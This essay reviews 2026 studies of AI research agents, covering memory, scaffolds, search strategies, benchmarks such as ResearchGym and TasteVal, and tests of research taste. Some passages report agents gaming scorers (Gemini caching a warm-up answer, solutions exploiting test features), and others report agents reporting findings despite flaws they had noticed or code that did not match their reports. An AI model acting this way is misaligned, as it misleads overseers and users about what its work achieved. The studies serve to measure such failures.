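The logs show both strategic and practical benefits of keeping an agent's memory. In one sorting task, GPT-5.5 had learned that one method was slow and moved on, but the restarted agent went back to it. In a task on speeding up attention, a central operation in language models, both of Gemini's continuations arrived at the same plan but scored very differently. Only the one with its memory intact still had the carefully tuned code, and the other couldn't reproduce the settings that made it fast.

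Experience from earlier attempts hurt performance when it preserved a mistake. In a cryptography task, DeepSeek had tried the stronger algorithm, found it slow and given up. The agent with that memory stayed with a weaker method, while the restarted agent tried the stronger algorithm again, got it right and overtook the first agent. On another task, GLM-5.2 likewise kept refining one approach, while a fresh start led to a better one.

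Experience helped overall, which is consistent with the success of restarts on RE-Bench because one lucky attempt was enough there. Li and colleagues compared only a single next step, which gave a restarted agent no time to relearn what it had lost. Their experiment therefore measures the immediate benefit of experience, and the gap between experienced and restarted agents might be smaller a few rounds later.

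They also tested whether lessons from one task help on another. Each model summarized its best run on one task and was given that summary before attempting other tasks of the same kind. DeepSeek's average rose by 0.093 over 19 tasks, and its zero scores fell from 13 of 57 runs to none. Its lessons were mainly about checking the rules, testing the result and undoing bad changes, so much of its earlier low average probably came from carelessness rather than a lack of ability.

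The lessons didn't always transfer well. Opus 4.7 spent six rounds on a caching trick from the source task, although the new inputs rarely repeated and caching slowed the program down. Gemini learned to game the scoring by storing the answer to a calculation during the warm-up and returning it during the timed test, which produced a large apparent gain without speeding anything up.

### Telling an agent to try something bigger

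Li and colleagues also ran three of the models in other coding scaffolds. Switching scaffolds changed a model's best-of-three score by at most 0.035, although it raised Kimi's average by up to 0.055. These differences are small compared with the gain from replacing AIDE with MARS on MLE-bench. This is probably because AIDE and MARS each impose their own search procedure, while the scaffolds Li and colleagues tested are general coding tools that leave most decisions to the model.

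A scaffold with more specific instructions did better. Claude Opus 4.8 read LongCat's logs on three software-optimisation tasks and revised the scaffold over four rounds. The revised scaffold included instructions to work out what the scorer rewards, protect the best version so far, and attempt one larger structural change when progress stalled. After every five saved versions, it prompted the agent to consider whether it was stuck. On one task, LongCat responded by rewriting its Python program in C, which raised its score from about 0.37 to 0.68.

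The average score rose by 0.12 on the three tasks that Opus had studied and by 0.06 on the other software-optimisation tasks. GPT-5.5 gained 0.03 with the same scaffold. Scores on other kinds of task did not clearly improve, so these rules didn't fix poor strategy in general.

Even so, LongCat could evidently plan and carry out the rewrite, but didn't until the scaffold prompted it to reconsider. Some agents in RE-Bench similarly kept to their first approach, and *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that agents in open-ended projects also committed too early. As with MARS, the model still had to come up with the idea itself, though the scaffold gave it a useful habit.

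### Three new approaches in 252 solutions

To see whether the agents had found anything new, Li and colleagues took each model's best of three solutions to each task. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the 252 solutions into eight categories, and the researchers checked every solution it had labelled a new approach. Only three (1.2%) kept the label. The largest group, with 111 solutions, combined several known techniques. Another 16 exploited some feature of the test, and GPT-5.5 produced half of those.

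The three new approaches came from GLM, Kimi and LongCat, not from the two models with the best peak scores. To predict the next frame of a video, for example, Kimi estimated how the parts of the picture were moving and shifted the previous frame accordingly. This method used familiar components but wasn't the standard way to do the task. None of the three solutions involved a new basic technique.

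The count is probably a fair guide to how rarely agents depart from standard methods on these tasks. It may be slightly too low, because the researchers reviewed only the solutions that Opus had flagged as new and could have missed others. There is also no human count to compare it with. Many of the tasks have well-known solutions that an expert with eight hours might sensibly use too. A lack of new ideas therefore isn't necessarily a failure of strategy, as the NanoGPT speedrun also showed.

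Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, compared AI-generated ideas with human work. They used five idea-generating methods and five language models to produce 219,655 research ideas across 12 fields. They started each idea from five related papers and prompted the models for something novel. They then converted the ideas and human papers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measured the distance between them, which is near zero for two texts about the same thing.

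| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common topics that they covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The AI ideas were closer to one another and to their starting papers. About 90% included a method that the starting papers lacked, but only 10.5% included a new question. More elaborate methods of generating ideas didn't close the gap.

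The result fits the figure of three in 252, but the comparison of distances probably favours people. A human paper counted as a follow-up if it cited even one of the five starting papers, perhaps only in passing, while the AI ideas were explicitly based on all five. Published papers have also come through months of work and review. Four of the five models were fairly small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters, although the larger GPT-5.4 produced an even narrower range of ideas. Nobody carried out the ideas, so the study can't show whether the narrower range would lead to worse research. Having few new questions doesn't put an agent at a disadvantage on benchmark tasks, because the question is fixed.

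### Changing the search strategy but not the coding tools

Stage scores describe what an agent did, but they can't show what would have happened if it had searched differently. Zou and colleagues tested this directly in FML-bench, published in May 2026. They replaced the coding tools of six research agents with the same simple code editor. Every agent used GPT-5.4 and had 100 experiments per run. The agents still differed in their prompts, their memory, and how they chose what to try next.

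The 18 tasks cover ten areas of machine learning, including privacy, fairness and learning from few examples. Each agent attempted every task three times. Zou and colleagues then built a seventh agent, AdaptiveSearch, to test an explanation for the results.

| Agent | How it searches | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveSearch | Builds on its best version until progress stalls, then follows several branches | 0.208 |
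| AI Scientist v2 | Searches a tree of versions in four stages and keeps a journal | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | Keeps a change only if the score improves | 0.192 |
| AIDE | Searches a tree of versions, usually from the best one | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve | Keeps a varied population of programs and modifies them | 0.151 |
| AI Scientist v1 | Lists its ideas at the start and tests each separately | 0.132 |
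| AIRA | Searches a tree, balancing promising branches against neglected ones | 0.132 |

Autoresearch, the simplest agent, almost tied with the elaborate AI Scientist v2. Zou and colleagues attribute this to differences between tasks in how often a small change helps. Autoresearch came first on tasks where small changes often raised the score, and sixth on tasks where they rarely did. In a task on training an image model without labels, for instance, it improved the score by 0.003, compared with 0.113 for AI Scientist v2. Sticking with the current approach is therefore a good strategy on some tasks.

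AdaptiveSearch is based on this idea. It works like Autoresearch until a set number of experiments pass without progress, then branches out from several of its best versions. LongCat's revised scaffold used a similar rule. AdaptiveSearch's lead of 0.015 is encouraging but not conclusive, because Zou and colleagues tested it on the same 18 tasks that they drew the idea from, and because the lead is small compared with the variation between runs on many of those tasks.

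A few tasks strongly influence the averages. AI Scientist v2 beat its predecessor by 0.061 overall, and about 70% of that lead came from two tasks, one on privacy and one on learning new categories without forgetting old ones. The study shows that the search method can matter a lot on a particular task, but its ranking of the methods could easily change with a different set of tasks.

Zou and colleagues also found that runs that improved on the starting program sooner tended to finish with higher scores. The number of distinct kinds of solution an agent tried and the number of tokens it used made no apparent difference. The link with early improvement is hard to interpret because they pooled the runs from all 18 tasks. An easy task produces both early improvements and high scores, so the two would be correlated even if improving early did not itself help.

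FML-bench isolates the scaffold's contribution to strategy better than the other studies do. It doesn't compare how well different models choose, because GPT-5.4 supplied the ideas for every agent.

### ResearchGym: handing the agent the winning idea

An agent that fails to improve on existing research may lack a good idea or may be unable to make one work. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tried to distinguish these two causes. They chose five award-winning or highlighted papers from 2025 conferences and removed each paper's new method from its code. The agent received the data, the scoring program and the older methods used for comparison in the paper. It had to beat the best of these methods on the main part of the task and complete the other parts, 39 in all across the five papers.

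GPT-5 attempted each task three times, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per run. It beat the best older method in one of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of a task's parts on average. About 85% of its tool calls worked. A high success rate for single steps, like the execution scores in *Beyond Final Scores*, can therefore occur alongside a low success rate for the whole project.

The successful run was on a method for explaining predictions about time series, and Garikaparthi and colleagues report that it also beat the published solution. That claim depends on averaging two measures. The agent scored 0.589 on one, above the published solution's 0.463, but its 0.525 on the other was below both the published solution (0.602) and the older method (0.573).

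In a further test, the researchers told the agent the main idea of the missing method, but not how to implement it. This should have been enough if the agent had only lacked a good idea, but the agent still didn't beat the older methods on any task. On a reinforcement-learning task, it described the idea correctly in its plan, but the code meant to produce new training data never produced any. Its final score was about 2% of the published result.

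Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that execution was a bigger obstacle than ideas. Their study is one of the more direct tests of the question, and its conclusion contradicts the usual view of the early agents. It tests strategy only partly, because an agent with a good idea must still divide its time and notice when something is wrong. The hint may also have helped somewhat. On a task about splitting scientific text into units for a language model, the agent reached 83% of the published result with the hint and 49% in its best run without it, though these figures come from very few runs.

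### Waiting for experiments that had stopped

Many of the agent's failures in ResearchGym involved poor time management. Scores usually stopped rising after about nine hours. When the researchers gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, the agent mostly spent them on retries and repeated experiments and did not improve its result.

The agent did worse when it had a tool for launching several jobs at once, completing 11.2% of the parts. In one run it started three training jobs, saw empty logs, assumed the jobs had failed and cancelled them all after 52 minutes.

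Claude Code with Opus 4.5 made the opposite mistake and treated a crashed training job as if it were still running. The job's log stopped changing at 12:57. Between 20:46 and 22:13 the agent checked the log six times and noted that its timestamp hadn't changed, but concluded that the computer was probably slow to write to the file. Both agents needed a quick way to test whether a job was still running, and neither looked for one. These errors are strategic in the sense that they wasted most of a working day, although better software for monitoring jobs could have prevented them.

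The agents also kept returning to the same ideas. The researchers examined more than 20 runs on a task where a model must learn new categories without forgetting old ones. In every run, the agent combined a small trainable add-on with a penalty for changing important weights, and it usually gave the combination a new name. Agents rarely searched the literature for other ideas, though the instructions encouraged it. As in PostTrainBench, the search was narrow, but this doesn't show that another approach would have worked.

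ResearchGym is small, and GPT-5 was already an older model by the time of *Beyond Final Scores*. Newer agents might finish far more of the work. With twice the time and budget, Codex with GPT-5.2 completed 63% of the parts on average but still didn't beat the older methods on the main measures.

### Flaws that agents found and left in

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined complete attempts at 100 research tasks from seven scientific fields. Eight combinations of model and scaffold each attempted every task once. The agents had to plan a study, run it, write a report and review their own work. Seventy of the tasks had no score to aim for.

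Fei and colleagues listed 45 kinds of failure, and a judging agent searched the code, logs and reports of all 800 attempts for them. It found 12,712 instances, of which 7.9% were engineering problems such as crashes and numerical errors. That share depends on how the researchers grouped the failures, so it gives less support than it appears to for the view that agents now execute well. In 72% of attempts, the code didn't do what the report described, which they count as a failure of honesty about the evidence rather than of engineering. Counting it as an engineering problem would raise the engineering share to about 12%. The share also depends on how finely they divided each group, since a group with more entries on the list can collect more instances.

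The most common failure doesn't depend on this grouping. In 82.5% of attempts, the agent noticed a serious flaw in its own work and reported its conclusion anyway. One agent compared a simple method for forecasting a building's energy use with a neural network and reported that the simple method's error was 22.4% lower, but the network had barely learned anything. The agent wrote in its own review that this made the main finding "uninterpretable", yet still put that finding at the start of its summary. Retraining the network or adding an even simpler comparison would have taken little work.

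Another problem was how agents divided their effort. One agent had six sub-problems, and its overall score was the average of their scores. Five scored between −2.4 and 0.9, and the sixth scored −12.1. The agent identified the sixth as the main problem, tried once to fix it and concluded that it didn't have enough data. It spent its remaining effort raising another sub-problem's score from 0.38 to 0.79, which improved the average by 0.07. Raising the sixth score halfway to zero would have improved the average by about 1. Whether this was a bad decision depends on whether the agent was right about the data.

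The judging agent agreed fairly well with experts on 50 attempts, with a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Fei and colleagues say that judgments about an agent's reasoning are less certain than those about visible mismatches between code and report. They also did not have people attempt the same tasks, though human researchers sometimes publish results despite known weaknesses.

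Fei and colleagues attribute these failures to the models, because the same ones appeared in all eight combinations of model and scaffold. But no model ran in more than one scaffold, and six of the eight combinations used Claude Code, so the study can't separate the models' effects from the scaffolds'. Fei and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, having the scaffold refuse a report while its own review lists an unresolved flaw. This check would help only with flaws the agent had already found, not when the agent had never considered another explanation.

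## Experiments that separate choosing experiments from coding them

To learn which models choose experiments well, researchers need to hold the coding fixed, as FML-bench did, but vary the model that chooses the experiments. Two studies from October 2026 did this. In TasteVal, models designed experiments one at a time and saw each result before planning the next, and the best model got more from its computing budget than human experts did. In rTaste, models ranked their own experiments before seeing any results, and there is little evidence that their rankings were useful.

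### A researcher that can't write code

TasteVal has eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn keep secret so that solutions don't end up in training data. They published a ninth task that isn't part of the benchmark. In that task, the agent picks 500 million tokens of training text for a small language model from a pool of about five billion tokens in nine languages. The training program is fixed apart from a few settings, and the final score is the model's prediction error, averaged equally across the languages.

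The pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. Giving each language an equal share of the training text would mean repeating the Zulu pages four or five times. The programming isn't difficult, but the researcher has to decide whether that much repetition still helps, how strictly to filter out spam, and how many trial runs to use to test these choices.

The model under test acts as the researcher. It describes an experiment in ordinary language, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, writes the program, runs it and reports the results. The researcher can watch the training curves, cancel a run, search the web and keep notes, but it can't run experiment code or see the coding agent's programs.

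Several rules keep the coding agent from making strategic decisions. If a description leaves out something important, the coding agent marks the experiment as failed and lists what was missing instead of guessing. One monitoring model rejects descriptions that are too vague or that dictate the code, and another rejects reports that suggest what to try next.

Each attempt ends after 40 hours of use on one H100 GPU or 120 hours of clock time, whichever comes first. Thinking uses no GPU time. The researcher sees validation scores, but the final grade comes from a hidden test set.

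Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read up on the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours. The experts then directed the same coding agent as the models did. The agent was not told whether its instructions came from a person or a model.

### The compute multiplier

The compute multiplier is the experimental compute an expert needs to reach a given score, divided by what the model needs to reach it. Two attempts rarely finish with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores, $s^*$:

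$$M = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s^*)}{C_{\text{model}}(s^*)}$$

Here $C$ is the number of GPU-hours an attempt took to first reach $s^*$. For the attempt with the lower final score, $C$ is the full 40 hours.

Suppose scores are normalised so that a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the expert's final solution, after 40 hours, scores 1. One model reaches 1 after 20 hours and ends at 1.5, so its compute multiplier is 40/20, or 2. Another model ends at 0.8 after 40 hours. The expert reached 0.8 after 10 hours, so this model's multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

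Jaffe and Sherburn also report a performance multiplier, which is the final normalised score. In this example, it is 1.5 for the better model and 0.8 for the other.

A multiplier of 2 means the model gets as far in 20 hours as the expert does in 40 on the same GPU. It doesn't mean the model could match the expert in the same time with half as many GPUs, because a longer run gives more chances to learn from results.

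This measure works poorly at both ends of the scale. Once a model beats the expert's final score, its multiplier depends only on how quickly it reached that score, and very weak models all get the same low value. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with a reference of roughly its own era (GPT-4, the human experts or Claude Opus 5.0) and convert the result into human units. For the newest models, they multiply the model's lead over Opus 5.0 by Opus 5.0's estimated lead over the experts.

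### Models overtake the experts

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, with six attempts per task. These are some of the results, with 95% intervals for the compute multiplier:

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 |
| Best human expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
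| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.54) | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.21) | 0.53 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above the experts' score. If anything, the comparison disadvantages the models, because the human figure is the best of about three attempts per task and the model figures are averages. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

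The figure of 2.3 is much less certain than the ranking suggests. A model's multiplier can differ between tasks by orders of magnitude, and there are only eight tasks, so a different set could give quite a different average. Opus 5.5 also declined one of them, though leaving that task out for everyone barely changes its result. The conversion through Opus 5.0 adds uncertainty too. The performance multiplier compares Opus 5.5 with the experts directly and also puts the model ahead, with an interval of 1.01 to 1.31.

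When o1 directed a much better programmer than itself for 40 GPU-hours, it got no further than the experts did in about three, so poor coding can't explain its low score. Jaffe and Sherburn report that older models such as o1 often got one solution working and then used the rest of the budget to adjust its settings, much as METR saw agents do on RE-Bench. The early view that agents code well but choose badly therefore seems to have been right about the strategy of 2024 models and out of date by autumn 2026, at least for tasks like these.

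Splitting the choice of experiments from the coding could have held models back, since a researcher that never sees the code may miss things. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do all eight tasks alone, writing its own code. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it directed a copy of itself. Working alone, it did about three times as many training runs but scored its work half as often.

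### Why the multiplier grows faster than the score

Since the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). In the same attempts, their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration.

The difference arises mostly because later experiments bring smaller gains than early ones, so the last gains in score take most of the compute. Suppose an expert scores 0.7 after 5 hours, 0.8 after 10, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. If three successive models finish at 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, their compute multipliers are 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The multiplier rises fourfold while the score rises by only a quarter.

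The real figures show the same pattern. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, about nine months apart, the compute multiplier rose roughly eightfold, from 0.28 to 2.30, while the final score rose about 1.6-fold, from 0.70 to 1.14.

The flattening curve may also explain part of the acceleration. Before December 2025, the compute multiplier was doubling every 14.0 months, about as slowly as the score. Weak models finish at scores that experts pass in their first few hours, where the curve is steep and a much better score takes experts only a little more time. As models approach the experts' final scores, small gains start to take experts many hours. Comparing each model with a reference near its level should reduce this effect but can't remove it, because the references' progress also flattens.

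Which trend matters depends on the question. For a laboratory short of GPUs, reaching the same result with half the compute is valuable, and the compute multiplier measures this directly. The 3.0-month figure is not evidence that the research itself is getting twice as good every three months.

### How the models got better

Newer models keep finding improvements for longer. Only 21% of GPT-5's attempts improved after the first 30 GPU-hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's.

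More thinking between experiments also seems to help. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at the highest. Jaffe and Sherburn then tried a scaffold that made it keep thinking and reading, for up to 200,000 tokens, while each experiment ran. In these runs it often wrote down the result it expected and conditions for stopping the experiment early. Its efficiency rose by a further factor of about 1.4, though the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is also consistent with no gain.

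Fable 5.1 was still worse than the experts at deciding whether a gain was real, and it rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. It also tended to pack several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea halfway through. So a model can match or beat the experts overall while being worse at one of the main strategic decisions.

The better results didn't come from new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model with web access sort 540 submissions by originality. Most submissions from weaker attempts followed an existing recipe, while those from stronger attempts mostly combined several known methods. Few changed a method structurally, and none contained a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions were similar, with 72% combining known methods and 8% modifying one. As with the 252 solutions in *Beyond Final Scores*, this pattern reflects what the tasks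 reward as much as it reflects the models.

### Is this taste, or just optimisation?

Every TasteVal task supplies a number to improve and a quick, reliable way to measure it. Doing well on such a task is arguably optimisation rather than taste. A scientist with good taste might notice that a question isn't worth asking or that the metric rewards the wrong thing, but noticing either would not raise a model's TasteVal score.

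Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this objection by hiding the metric on four of the tasks. The researcher knew that a hidden score existed but not how the scorer computed it, and had no validation data. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models responded by building their own test sets. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it expected in the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and its scores on that data were often poor predictors of the real score.

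Having a clean metric therefore seems to roughly double performance, although with four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had the metric when they set the baseline, and their performance might have dropped as much without it. The experiment also doesn't answer most of the objection, because a hidden score still existed and the researcher only had to guess at it.

The objection is partly a matter of definition. Improving a given number still takes strategy, and o1's failure shows that this isn't trivial. TasteVal measures that strategy better than the framing score in *Beyond Final Scores*, which also depends on coding skill. But Jaffe and Sherburn's definition of research taste includes picking interesting problems, and they acknowledge that TasteVal fixes the problem in advance. They also note that working with one GPU and fast scoring is very different from research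 at a leading laboratory, where a single experiment can take far more compute.

Jaffe and Sherburn replaced an expert's guess in the AI Futures Model with their own estimate of how fast taste has recently improved. The share of simulations in which improving taste is enough to keep AI progress accelerating rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The calculation assumes that skill at choosing problems grows as fast as skill at choosing experiments, which TasteVal can't test. If skill at choosing problems grows more slowly, the 88% is too high and the 2028 date is too early.

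### rTaste: choosing before the results come in

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave models more control over the research question. Six models each received seven recent papers on language processing, with their code, and had to propose five small experiments inspired by each paper. Every proposal included a hypothesis and a prediction that some measurement would pass a stated threshold. The model then estimated the probability that each prediction would come true and ranked the five experiments by how worthwhile they were.

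A separate coding agent attempted all five experiments, including the one at the bottom of the list. This is the most useful feature of the design, because researchers normally run only the experiments they prefer and don't find out whether the rejected ones would have been better. Each experiment had at most 45 minutes on one A100 GPU. The coding agent was either Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, and both were used for all six models, so a good idea couldn't fail because the model that proposed it was weak at coding.

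Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 then audited the results. They judged whether each experiment was valid and matched its description, and rated its research value from 0 to 3. Two models searched the literature for similar earlier work.

Of the 415 experiments, 194 (47%) were sound, valuable and new by these standards. Being new was fairly easy, because the papers were only weeks old and few people had had time to follow them up. Only 73 of the 194 also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. Kanke had asked the models to list obvious follow-ups after reading each paper, and 44% of all the experiments matched something on those lists. For one paper, on generating text faster, all eight runs of the four larger models began with the same check of the paper's correctness argument.

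Because the coding was the same for every model, rTaste can show differences in the choice of experiments that a test of code quality would miss. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, proposed sound experiments as often as GPT-6.1 Sol did. But only 38% of Luna's sound experiments produced informative evidence about the hypothesis, compared with 74% of Sol's.

### Did the rankings help?

An agent's top-ranked experiment was also the auditors' favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. This is weak evidence that the agent can choose between experiments, because taking the first one it had written down worked about as well. The ranking beat this rule by three percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 15.

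In 47% of cases, agents gave the top rank to the experiment they had written first. They also tended to write obvious experiments first. The lists of obvious follow-ups included 61% of first-written experiments and 35% of fifth-written ones.

Ranking the ideas did no better than taking them in the order they were written, but this doesn't prove that the agents lacked judgment. They may have written their best ideas first, as a person might, which would leave little for a ranking to add. It is more damaging that their top choice was no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

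The forecasts were somewhat better. Kanke scored them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome. A forecast of 70% for something that happens scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, and lower is better. The agents averaged 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast based only on how often such predictions came true on the other papers. But a fresh copy of the same model did about as well after seeing only the paper and the five descriptions, so reading the code and searching the literature made no measurable difference to the agent's forecasts.

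Jaffe and Sherburn also tested how well models predict scores, using 1,173 experiments from TasteVal. In this test, models saw the scores of earlier experiments in the same attempt. A simple baseline guesses that the next score will equal the last one. The best forecasts closed about half the gap between that baseline and the limit set by random variation.

Each agent sets the threshold for its own prediction, so a prediction that comes true doesn't necessarily mean the experiment was good. In one case, four runs tested whether a model's own mistakes do more harm than random mistakes of the same size, and all four results supported the idea. Three runs set the threshold at five percentage points and passed, while the fourth set it at eight and failed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol generally set stricter tests than the Claude models and passed about half as often, but they proposed two-thirds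 of the experiments that went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way.

### Models grading models

Every quality label in rTaste came from a language model, and Kanke had no people do the same task. Two of the three auditors were also among the models that proposed experiments and the agents that ran them.

This matters most for the rankings. The auditors saw the results before they judged, and they favoured experiments whose predictions had come true, mostly because these gave clearer evidence. They also favoured obvious follow-ups. The agents' rankings leaned the same way, with predictions coming true for 47% of the experiments they ranked first and 29% of those they ranked last. The 38% match with the auditors could therefore come from a preference that language models share, and be weak evidence of which experiments a good scientist would want. Agents' rankings also agreed more with models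 from the same company than with models from others.

Conversely, if the auditors undervalue unusual experiments, an agent that ranked a bold idea first would look worse than it was. Human experts would have to grade at least some of the 415 experiments to settle this.

The auditors also judged 18% of the experiments coded by Opus 5.5 to be unsound, compared with 3% of those coded by GPT-6.1 Sol. The two models took turns coding across papers, so the difference in coding quality probably didn't favour any one model much, but it adds noise to a small study that did each run only once.

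The agents also knew that all five experiments would run regardless of rank, so they had little reason to think hard about the order. In TasteVal, by contrast, every poor choice used up GPU-hours. This is one reason Opus 5.5 could do so well there and show no clear skill at ranking here. Another is that it proposed about 24 experiments per task in TasteVal, so it could use feedback to recover from mediocre first guesses.

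### Judging proposals that nobody runs

Some studies skip the experiments and ask models to choose between written proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only proposal pairs where the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

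Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researchers' preference on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so even this result is close to chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were no better than chance, although both are strong at long agentic tasks.

Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time. They took scores from a different pair of researchers who had rated the same proposals, drew one score at random for each proposal, and checked whether the higher score went to the proposal labeled the winner. This only roughly approximates one person comparing two proposals, because the two scores often came from different people. Agreement was 83% when one other researcher had scored both proposals, but this was the case for only 50 of the 92 pairs.

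The human figure also depends on discussion. Before the researchers talked, agreement across the wider set of ratings was only 53%. In an online exchange about *TASTE*, a reader objected that the people could discuss and revise their judgments while the models couldn't. The person who replied accepted the point about the procedure, but argued that varying a model's reasoning effort was a more principled way to give it extra thought. Extra effort helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest setting. The gap between 60% and 77% is therefore between a model working alone and people who had discussed the questions, on questions where discussion had produced clear answers.

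A small test of choosing future directions has a similar problem with its answer key. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) showed eight models a project's goal and results, then two possible next steps. The project's own authors had recommended one, and the other came from a similar paper. The models picked the authors' step in 45.0% to 67.5% of 80 pairs. A pick counted only if the model made it again with the options swapped, so guessing would give 25%.

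Ten people who tried some of the pairs chose the authors' step 61% of the time, but they saw each pair in only one order, so guessing would have given them 50%. The authors' choice isn't necessarily the better one, and Trehan and Chopra don't treat it as correct. Simply picking the option more similar to the project in wording and topic could beat every model, since it would match the authors in 80% of pairs.

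Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had models write proposals instead of choosing between them. Six models read the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The researchers then measured how closely these resembled the papers that people published in 2026, using the similarity of those papers to one another as a baseline. The proposals reached about 26% of that baseline for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas. They often addressed the same problems as the human papers but rarely proposed the same concrete approach.

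Similarity to what people did next is an odd measure of good judgment, because it would count a brilliant idea that nobody else had as a miss. Zhong and colleagues checked for this by having experts review proposals and papers without knowing which was which. The proposals that matched no human paper got the worst ratings, so most of them were probably not good ideas that people had missed. The comparison still favors people, who could read one another's new work during 2026, while the models' library stopped at 2025. The models also included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

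### The same ideas before and after execution

Another problem with expert ratings is that they can change once someone does the work. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes two linked studies by Si and colleagues on whether language models can produce research ideas as good as experts' ideas. In the first, reviewers rated the models' ideas as significantly more novel than the human ones. In the second, researchers carried out ideas from the first, and the models' advantage disappeared, as Kanke notes.

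The likely reason is that a written proposal can excite a reviewer without being feasible. It can call for a dataset that doesn't exist or a comparison that would take a year. The person who carries it out has to replace those parts with something feasible, and the resulting project may be quite ordinary.

The result shows only that the models' ideas didn't keep their rated lead over the human ones, not that they were worse. It weakens every test that judges proposals without running them. In TASTE, 77% agreement shows that safety researchers share opinions about which proposals look better, but nobody ran the proposals to check whether those opinions were right. Fable 5 may have been right in some of the cases where it disagreed with the researchers.

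### Who picks the problem, and when the results arrive

These designs differ in how much they leave to the model and in what counts as a good choice.

| Study | Who picks the problem | Do results come back before the next choice? | Who or what judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | The benchmark's designers | Yes, after every experiment | An automatic scorer, with experts' scores for comparison |
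| rTaste | The model, starting from a given paper | No | Language models, after seeing the results |
| TASTE | The benchmark's designers | No experiments | Safety researchers |
| Trehan and Chopra | The authors of an existing paper | Earlier results only | The same authors' stated plans |
| IdeaTaste | The model, within a research area | No experiments | Similarity to later human papers, plus expert review |
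| Si and colleagues | The people and models who wrote the ideas | No, the work came after the ideas | Expert reviewers |

Models do best where someone else has picked the problem and results come back quickly. They look weaker where they must choose without feedback, but the studies that test this also have the least reliable judges, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the grading. The studies also tested different models. Opus 5.5, the strongest in TasteVal, came out after Baig and colleagues had published TASTE.

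Some evidence from political science suggests that choosing the problem is the harder part. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models' work with that of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones, but mostly failed to come up with better questions.

Kanke suggests a test that would combine the strengths of TasteVal and rTaste. An agent would propose its own experiments, divide a fixed budget among them, and revise the plan after the first results. Human researchers would do the same with an equal budget. Poor choices would leave less of the budget for better experiments, and the researchers' results would show how hard it is to choose well.

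## Research questions with no automatic score, judged by people

Open-ended tasks have no automatic scorer, so people have to read the work and decide whether it answers the question. The agent has no score to guide it either. An agent speeding up a training script can compare a run time of 40 minutes with one of 52, but an agent investigating whether a language model's personality has a measurable structure must first decide what evidence would answer the question.

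### Conference reviewers as judges

Developers can have experts judge an agent's research by submitting its papers to a conference without telling the reviewers which papers an AI wrote. In 2025, AI Scientist v2 produced three papers for a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. The same year, ACL, a leading conference on language processing, accepted a paper by an AI system called Zochi, whose developers had helped with the manuscript and the replies to reviewers.

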